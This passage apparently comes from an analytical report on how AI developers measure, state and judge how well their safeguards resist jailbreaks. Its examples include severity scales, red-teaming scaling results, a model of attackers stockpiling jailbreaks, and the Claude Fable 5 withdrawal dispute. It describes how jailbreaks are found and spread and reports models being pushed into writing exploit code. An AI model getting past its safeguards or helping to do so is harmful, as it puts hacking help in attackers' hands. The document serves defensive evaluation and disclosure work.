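A developer can measure *u* whenever its red team finds a jailbreak, by giving the jailbreak to people who match the novice's profile and timing them. How much they receive matters a great deal, so separate groups should get different amounts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

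| What the novices receive | Successes among 20 novices | Typical time for those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence description of the idea | 1 | 30 hours |
| A full written explanation | 7 | 6 hours |
| The finished prompt | 19 | 10 minutes |

With these results, the developer could tolerate a vague rumor about the jailbreak but would have to act quickly if somebody posted the prompt. The developer could not judge either risk well from the time the red-teamer spent, perhaps 200 hours. The smartcard version of the Common Criteria table separates finding an attack from using it for the same reason.

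The novices should work on the developer's machines, because anyone who sees the jailbreak could leak it. Software can grade the answers without displaying them, so nobody learns anything dangerous. But hiding the answers also makes it harder for novices to turn a description of the jailbreak into a working prompt, so the test may underestimate what they could do with a description alone.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

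In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that rates jailbreaks instead of attackers. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers hacking and has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get an initial level.

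| Axis | What raises the score | What it reveals about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take attackers further beyond the tools they already have | How much domain knowledge the user still needs, and whether even experts benefit |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets, tasks or types of attack | Little, since it describes the jailbreak |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who has the recipe needs less effort and skill to run an attack | How much jailbreaking skill the user needs |
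| Discoverability | The recipe is public or easy to find | How hard the finder had to work, and who else can get the result |

The scale distinguishes the person who finds a jailbreak from the person who uses it, and domain knowledge from jailbreaking skill. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if many of the answers it produces are wrong and only an expert could identify the correct ones, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

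If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced one extremely dangerous result, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover the flaw, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Getting a present-day model to find the same flaw is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The score changes only because other tools have improved, so a severity score needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared the model with.

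A single total can hide whether a jailbreak is hard to find or hard to use. Suppose a specialist took months to find a jailbreak that nobody else knows, but anyone could paste it in. A second jailbreak is on a public forum, but only a skilled jailbreaker can get it to work. If discoverability and ease of weaponization count equally, the two could get the same total, even though a single leak would let novices use the first and they still couldn't use the second. Assessors should publish the four scores beside the level, as with the five ratings in the Common Criteria table.

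Discoverability also combines how hard a jailbreak is to find with whether it is kept confidential. A jailbreak scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But confidentiality offers little protection if someone else could find the same jailbreak in an afternoon. The draft gives a full score to any jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public, but leaves the assessor to judge less extreme cases.

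The scale would need changes before anyone applied it to biology. It gives less weight to a jailbreak that helps only novices, which makes sense for hacking if novices could get the same help from public tools. But a novice who wants to make a biological weapon may be missing a detailed explanation of laboratory steps that every virologist knows.

### Depth and diffusion

Shortly before Anthropic's draft appeared, CNAS proposed four axes of its own to help the US government decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak. The axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

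CNAS's "unlocks" criterion measures how dangerous the released content is. It closely matches Anthropic's "capability gain" because both discount what attackers could get elsewhere. CNAS's "universality" resembles Anthropic's "breadth" but covers more, since Anthropic counts hacking tasks, while CNAS considers whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in a domain, or across several domains.

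Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single question from those that last through a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Deeper jailbreaks can take much longer to develop. CNAS reports that AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5 for single questions within hours but took days to extend the jailbreak to longer tasks. Depth also matters to the person reusing the jailbreak, because a novice who can't hack benefits most from a model that does the whole job.

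Diffusion combines discoverability with part of ease of weaponization. It measures how widely the jailbreak could spread, such as whether only one highly skilled team could use it or moderately skilled groups are already trading methods. CNAS also separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt, much as the reuse test separates an explanation from a finished prompt. A developer who has run that test could say how many more people each kind of publication would help.

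The Frontier Model Forum has since made an industry-wide proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a rating in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two companion systems: EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will soon exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps a security team decide how urgently to act. One lesson may be to rate a jailbreak's potential harm separately from its likely spread, since the spread can change quickly without any change in the potential harm.

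### Borrowing skill from an AI model

A novice can also use an AI model to write the jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* measured how much the quality of that model matters. The researchers removed the safeguards from 22 models and used them to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairs. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

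Attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. Targets became gradually harder to break as their scores approached those of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and success fell sharply once the target was the more capable model. For a typical target, the researchers fitted the curve

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

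where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). These are three examples:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 85% | 85% | 31% |
| 85% | 62% | 80% |

If somebody releases an open-weight model that scores 85% when the best available attacker had scored 62%, the predicted success rate against the 85% target rises from 5% to 31%, even though the target, its safeguards and the person running the attack are the same. The release may also make a jailbreak of the target less severe on the CJS scale, because attackers could get some of the same help directly from the new model.

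The percentages are a rough guide at best. Exam scores are a crude measure of defense, and four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them. The targets included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which are far behind today's models. A model trained to jailbreak other models might do better than its exam score suggests, although such models have often done poorly against newer targets.

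The researchers forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake people in general ability. But AISI's specialists still needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One reason may be that people apply what they learn from one break to the next, which is one of the abilities the researchers say their attackers lacked. Automated search has also reduced the labor experts need, as the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest.

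### When experts keep a jailbreak private

Some people who find a jailbreak may neither share it nor use it right away. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a strategic attacker may do better by waiting for a more capable model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to notice and block, so an attacker who uses it now may not have it when a more capable model is released.

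The essay presents this choice as a simple calculation. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, because the developer may improve its filters, somebody else may report the same method, or it may fail on newer models. Meanwhile, model capabilities double every *τ* months, and each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. A jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *d* months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

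*U*(*d*) = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*τ*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

*d** = *h* / ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if this is negative.

For *τ*, the essay uses about 4.3 months, METR's estimate of how quickly the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling. The formula then gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
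|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 times |

The five-year row is for comparison with software. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last that long, since developers replace their models much more often than most companies rewrite their software. If the half-life is less than about three months, waiting is never worthwhile.

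The calculation depends heavily on how the attacker's gain grows. If the gain doubled along with capabilities, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always do better by waiting longer, and so would never use it. If the gain leveled off because today's models can already do most of what a criminal needs, attackers would have less reason to wait. The essay acknowledges both possibilities.

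The calculation also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards when they discover an attack. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. This is plausible for state agencies, which already stockpile software exploits. It is less plausible for a criminal who needs money this month, or for a lone attacker who can't be sure of having the same opportunity in a year. The calculation leaves out using a jailbreak rarely and carefully, which might bring some benefit now without exposing it.

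If some attackers are waiting, the attacks that developers see are weaker than the ones they will eventually face. The essay adds that many capable people haven't started jailbreaking because current models aren't yet useful enough to them. A developer that has seen no sophisticated attacks in a year of logs has therefore learned little about well-funded groups. The logs are better evidence about novices, who have less to hide, but a stockpiled jailbreak could reach novices if its owner sold it or used it carelessly.

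### Retesting, watching for leaks and repairing

A developer can't stop experts from looking for jailbreaks, but it can reduce the chance that a working jailbreak reaches weaker attackers. This lowers *r* in the formula for the novice's chance. If quick repairs cut *r* from 20% to 2% in the example, the novice's chance would fall from about 12% to 2%, even though the safeguards would be no harder for an expert to break.

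How quickly a company must fix a jailbreak depends on the type of harm. Anthropic estimates that a non-expert would need dozens of biology queries over weeks or months. If that is right, the company could interrupt most such attackers even if a fix took several days. A hacker may need only one working exploit, which a model could write before anyone at the company had read the report of the jailbreak.

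Repairs also vary in how much they block. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks the technique that led the US government to restrict the model "in over 99% of cases". That is a strong result for a known technique, but a developer should also test close variants, since a skilled finder will try those next. Repeating the reuse test after a repair would show whether novices can still make the old jailbreak work with small changes.

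Developers can notice a leak by searching their logs for the same unusual text arriving from many unrelated accounts, and by watching the forums and markets where people trade jailbreaks. A service like the one Antipov describes would be harder to spot if it rewrote the prompt for each customer. Developers could then buy access and see what the service sends.

Some events should prompt a new test even when none is scheduled. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* recommends retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. Developers should also retest when a new technique is published, even if it was demonstrated on a competitor's model. Attackers may save jailbreaks until a more capable model comes out, so developers should expect to learn the most in the first weeks after a major release and have staff ready to make repairs.

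### Giving finders somewhere to report

Developers can fix a jailbreak sooner if the person who finds it tells them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics required researchers to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept being graded on a rubric they couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. It was also unclear whether a researcher could warn a second developer whose model had the same weakness.

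Anthropic's newer program, which covers jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program doesn't pay, so people who want money for a jailbreak still have a reason to take it elsewhere.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and that a disclosure program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of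 jailbreaks using a few examples.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse take in reports, grade them by a common rubric and notify every affected developer at once. The finder would keep quiet for a limited period while the developers made repairs, and could then publish. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Still, notifying everyone at once addresses a real problem, because if one developer repairs its model and the finder then publishes, novices can try the same jailbreak on other developers' models.

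CNAS would give the job to government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each jailbreak, test variants on other companies' models and decide when it was safe to publish. They could also respond to a serious case in ways a private clearinghouse couldn't, such as helping likely victims strengthen their networks. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret, and researchers might hesitate to report to it.

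The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. A developer could use those figures to estimate *e* and *r*, which it can't measure by hiring a red team.

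## Writing and judging a claim, with the Claude Fable 5 dispute as the example

A developer can put the attacker, the test and the result into one sentence:

An attacker with access *A*, skill *S*, and at most *H* hours and *D* dollars has at most probability *p* of getting usable answers to a share *r* of the requests in set *R*, as tested on a given date.

This has the same form as a cryptographer's (*t*, *q*, *ε*) claim, but *p* is an estimate from a test instead of a proven limit. The examples below come from the test plan for an OC2-like attacker, supposing that all ten red-teamers failed.

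| Slot | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, access | The interface, the kind and number of accounts, and whether bans applied | Ordinary customer accounts, with bans recorded but not enforced |
| *S*, skill | Domain knowledge and jailbreaking skill separately, and any tools or outside help | A security professional who has found new jailbreaks for individual requests and has personal attack programs |
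| *H*, hours | Hours for each attacker, or for each team that shares what it learns | 200 for each person |
| *D*, dollars | Spending on accounts, computing power and tools, apart from wages | $10,000 for each person |
| *p*, probability | An upper limit and the confidence in it | 26%, with 95% confidence |
| *r*, share | The share of requests, and whether one method has to work on all of them | 80%, with one method |
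| *R*, requests | The list or a precise description of it, and the standard for a usable answer | 20 secret hacking requests, answered at least half as well as without safeguards |
| Date | When the test took place, and on which version of the model and safeguards | The five weeks of the test, on the release version |

The developer could also describe this test as 2,000 hours of expert red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. That sounds much more reassuring than "at most a 26% chance", although both are based on the same ten failures.

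### What would refute the claim

A single success refutes a claim that an attacker will fail. It doesn't refute a claim that the attacker has at most a 10% chance, because if the chance were exactly 10%, about two in every 20 such attackers would succeed. The number of successes needed depends on *p*:

| Claimed limit on *p* | Attackers who must all fail to support it | Successes among 20 attackers that would refute it |
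|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 2 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 | 1 |

Both columns allow a 5% chance of error and assume that the attackers work independently. A developer needs a huge test to support a claim of very low probability, but a critic can refute it with only one or two successes. A claim of "at most 50%" can be supported with a small test and is hard to refute, but few customers would find it useful.

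A reader has to know when the developer ran the test, because a universal jailbreak posted later can make the claim out of date even if it was true at the time.

### Fable 5's launch, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners because of its hacking ability. Classifiers in Fable 5 look for hacking requests and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) give an idea of how much hacking ability the classifiers hold back. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88% of trials on known Firefox flaws, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8.

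In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. It also wrote that it probably wasn't possible to prevent them completely. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

People soon disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

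By June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had also got past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive then raised the finding with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

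On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening. The two sides give different accounts of the hours before. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), presidential adviser David Sacks says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused. An Anthropic source told Axios the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

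Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. It says the demonstration identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak, whereas CNAS refers to reports of successful jailbreaks at Amazon and several other companies.

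The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's earlier changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

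### Why officials took a narrow break seriously

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named the attackers he had in mind as military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On RAND's scale, their operations could reach OC4 or OC5, with at least 100 people working for a year or more. If a company's researchers could get past the safeguards within two days of the launch, officials could reasonably worry about what an intelligence agency would achieve in a year.

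Officials also had a reason to be stricter with Fable 5 than with other models. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic argued, probably correctly, that every model on the market is open to narrow jailbreaks. But a jailbreak can't make a model do more than it is capable of, and Fable 5 could do more than its competitors.

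The decision may also have rested on more than Amazon's report. S&P Global (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, telling Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

The remedy the government reportedly demanded is harder to defend. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. In the template, that means a *p* of zero for every attacker and every request, which no developer knows how to achieve.

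### Reconciling the accounts of AISI's test

Before the launch, AISI tested the final version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote three days later that no tester had found one. CNAS emphasizes that AISI had a jailbreak within hours. AISI's own summary, which Anthropic printed in the system card, is consistent with all three:

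| What AISI asked the model to do | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer single questions, for example about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | The jailbreak got answers | Within a few hours |
| Carry out several steps of an attack with software tools | The jailbreak sometimes worked | About two more days |
| Complete a long attack task from start to finish | No reliable success | Testing continued at launch |

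The accounts differ mainly in which requests they count. Someone who worries about single questions would say that AISI broke the safeguards in an afternoon. Anthropic was mostly concerned with long tasks that the model carries out alone, and the safeguards had not clearly failed on those. AISI called the results interim and warned readers not to compare its times with those for other models, because much of the work had gone into adapting its methods to long tasks.

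The system card also contains a more specific prediction than the launch claim. Anthropic expected its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This gives the attackers' skill level and a rough time, but not the set of requests it covers. AISI refuted the prediction within hours if it covers single questions, but AISI's interim results are consistent with it if it covers only complete long tasks.

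### The launch claim in the template

The system card describes the bounty participants' access, which the launch post left out, and is more specific about the hours, the requests and the version they attacked. Neither document fills the slots for skill, dollars or probability:

| Slot | Launch post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Not stated | A competition website, without API access or a way to rewind a conversation after a block |
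| Skill | Not stated | Not stated for the public bounty |
| Hours | "over 1,000" in total | "on the order of 1,000" in total, estimated from about 100,000 attempts |
| Dollars | Not stated | Not stated |
| Probability | No limit given | No limit given |
| Share | Universal: the model responds as if it had no safeguards | Universal: the method unblocks most or all hacking tasks |
| Requests | Hacking in general | Realistic tasks such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system |
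| Date and version | June 9, Fable 5 | June 5, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

The last row changes the meaning of the claim most. The 1,000 hours come from a public bounty in which people attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards Anthropic describes as similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

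Public participants made about 100 attempts per hour of estimated effort, or one every 36 seconds. At that pace, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken only 20 hours of work on Fable 5. The private participants may well have spent longer on each, but the launch post's figure is weak evidence of how much time people spent on the model Anthropic was releasing.

Even if all 1,000 hours had gone into Fable 5, and the participants were as skilled as an OC2 attacker, the result would support only a modest claim. By the earlier rule for zero successes, such an attacker could still have up to a 45% chance of success in 200 hours.

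The smaller tests in the system card are more informative because they include more about the attacker:

- One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single questions. This is good evidence about people who only paste in what they find online.
- Trajectory Labs, a security testing company, spent five days adapting a jailbreak to the launch safeguards on Opus 4.8. It then got the model to exploit a Firefox flaw. About five days of work with another method produced no universal jailbreak.
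- 10a Labs, another testing company, spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed.
- Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

Anthropic could have claimed from these results that its defenses protected strongly against people who rely on public jailbreaks and delayed specialists at least somewhat. This claim would have been narrower than the one in the launch post, but a reader could have checked it against a particular attacker.

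### What a named attacker would have settled

The launch post mentions only people who could profit from cyberattacks as potential hackers, but Lutnick's letter was about military intelligence. If Anthropic had written before the launch that its tests covered criminals up to OC2 but not foreign intelligence services, officials would have known that the company wasn't claiming to stop the attackers they feared most. If it had claimed to stop intelligence services, any reviewer could have pointed out that 1,000 hours of bounty work were not enough to show it.

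The two sides could have had that argument before June 9. Axios quoted a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had told the government about the planned release several times, and Anthropic says it received explicit approval.

Stating the share *r* would also have shown that Amazon's result did not contradict the launch claim, since the system card had already reported narrow jailbreaks. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had disclosed that risk on launch day. The disagreement was over whether the risk was acceptable for a model this capable.

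### What it would not have settled

Naming an attacker wouldn't have shown how harmful the model's output was. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker who had only that output would have gained nothing new. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the model had done what defenders need it to do.

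However, Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers asked for, so it can't show whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi proposes an experiment that would. The testers would choose unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had been able to find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not. One person would then attack it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, without knowing where the flaw was, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did no better than the others, the jailbreak gave no uplift on that task.

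The two sides also had no agreed set of requests. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find in its low-risk part, where the classifiers block many requests only as a precaution. By that standard, most of Amazon's findings were minor. But it puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Anthropic intends to block, so the one piece of exploit code appears to be a real failure of the safeguards, although harmless in practice. An assessor could record both facts using the severity scale in the same post.

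Some of the government's concerns had little to do with jailbreaks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that an organization linked to China had gained access to Mythos, the restricted model. Even a perfect test of Fable 5's classifiers would not have addressed that suspicion, or settled who should have the authority to withdraw a model and how much risk justifies withdrawing it.

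### Common faults in claims and in reading them

The total hours spent on red-teaming don't show how skilled the testers were. On June 12, Anthropic referred to "thousands of hours" of red-teaming by the US government, AISI, private organizations and its own staff. AISI's specialists got answers to single questions within a few hours, while the public bounty's participants found only two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but an hour of testing by one group is clearly not equivalent to an hour by the other.

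Readers often take "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak". In its report on the launch, SecurityWeek wrote that independent red-teaming had "failed to uncover critical bypasses", although AISI and Trajectory Labs had both got past the safeguards on some hacking tasks. The opposite mistake is treating a narrow jailbreak as universal. Sacks described Amazon's finding as a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, but the published evidence shows a way around those guardrails for only one kind of task.

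Both sides also filled in parts of the claim after they had seen the result. Officials judged the launch claim against a foreign intelligence service, which the claim had never mentioned. Anthropic published its detailed list of what the classifiers should block only after the dispute, when it already knew which requests Amazon had used. Neither choice was necessarily wrong, but an outsider can't tell whether either side would have made the same choice before the test. A developer can avoid this suspicion by publishing, before the test, which attacker and requests the claim covers, or by giving these details in confidence to an outside reviewer if publishing them would help attackers.

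A claim can also become outdated when the tested system changes. Fable 5's hacking classifier became stricter on July 1, so the June results on hacking are probably too pessimistic now. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to allow more legitimate research, so results for the first version may now be too optimistic. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak is more recent evidence, but it concerns different attackers and requests, so it can't simply be added to the bounty's 1,000 hours.

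### A checklist for reading a system card

A reader who finds a robustness claim in a system card can ask:

1. Who attacked the model, and how skilled were they at jailbreaking and in the harmful field?
2. How many hours did each person or team spend, and did anyone measure the hours or only estimate them?
3. Did they have at least the access, money and tools of the attacker who matters?
4. Which requests did they try, and did success mean one answer, a complete task or most of a domain?
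5. What narrower jailbreaks did they find?
6. Did they attack this model with its release safeguards, or an earlier version or a substitute?
7. Have the safeguards or the known attacks changed since?
8. What result would show that the claim is false, and could an outsider produce it?

The last question can be a problem even in a long system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software. Those benchmarks mostly tested ability, but outsiders also can't reproduce results from a private set of jailbreak tasks.

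The checklist also works on a single sentence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Fable 5.1 in its opening summary as having safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The version is in the sentence, and the date is in the card. Fable 5.1 is available for general use, so the relevant attackers include anyone who can open an account. The sentence doesn't specify their skill, time or money. Taken literally, "prevent" means that *p* is zero for all of them, so one success on one covered task would refute the claim. Anthropic wrote in June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, so the sentence makes more sense as a description of what the safeguards are for than as a claim about how well they work.

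No one can test a claim about "certain tasks" without a list of those tasks. For hacking, the list could start with the categories from July, if the company still uses them. A reader has to look in the results of the robustness tests for the red team's skill and hours and for any narrower jailbreaks. The sixth question is especially important there, because much of the evidence for Fable 5 came from attacks on Opus 4.8. A result for Fable 5.1 could also come from an older model with similar classifiers, and the reader would then need a reason to believe that the new model is no easier to jailbreak.
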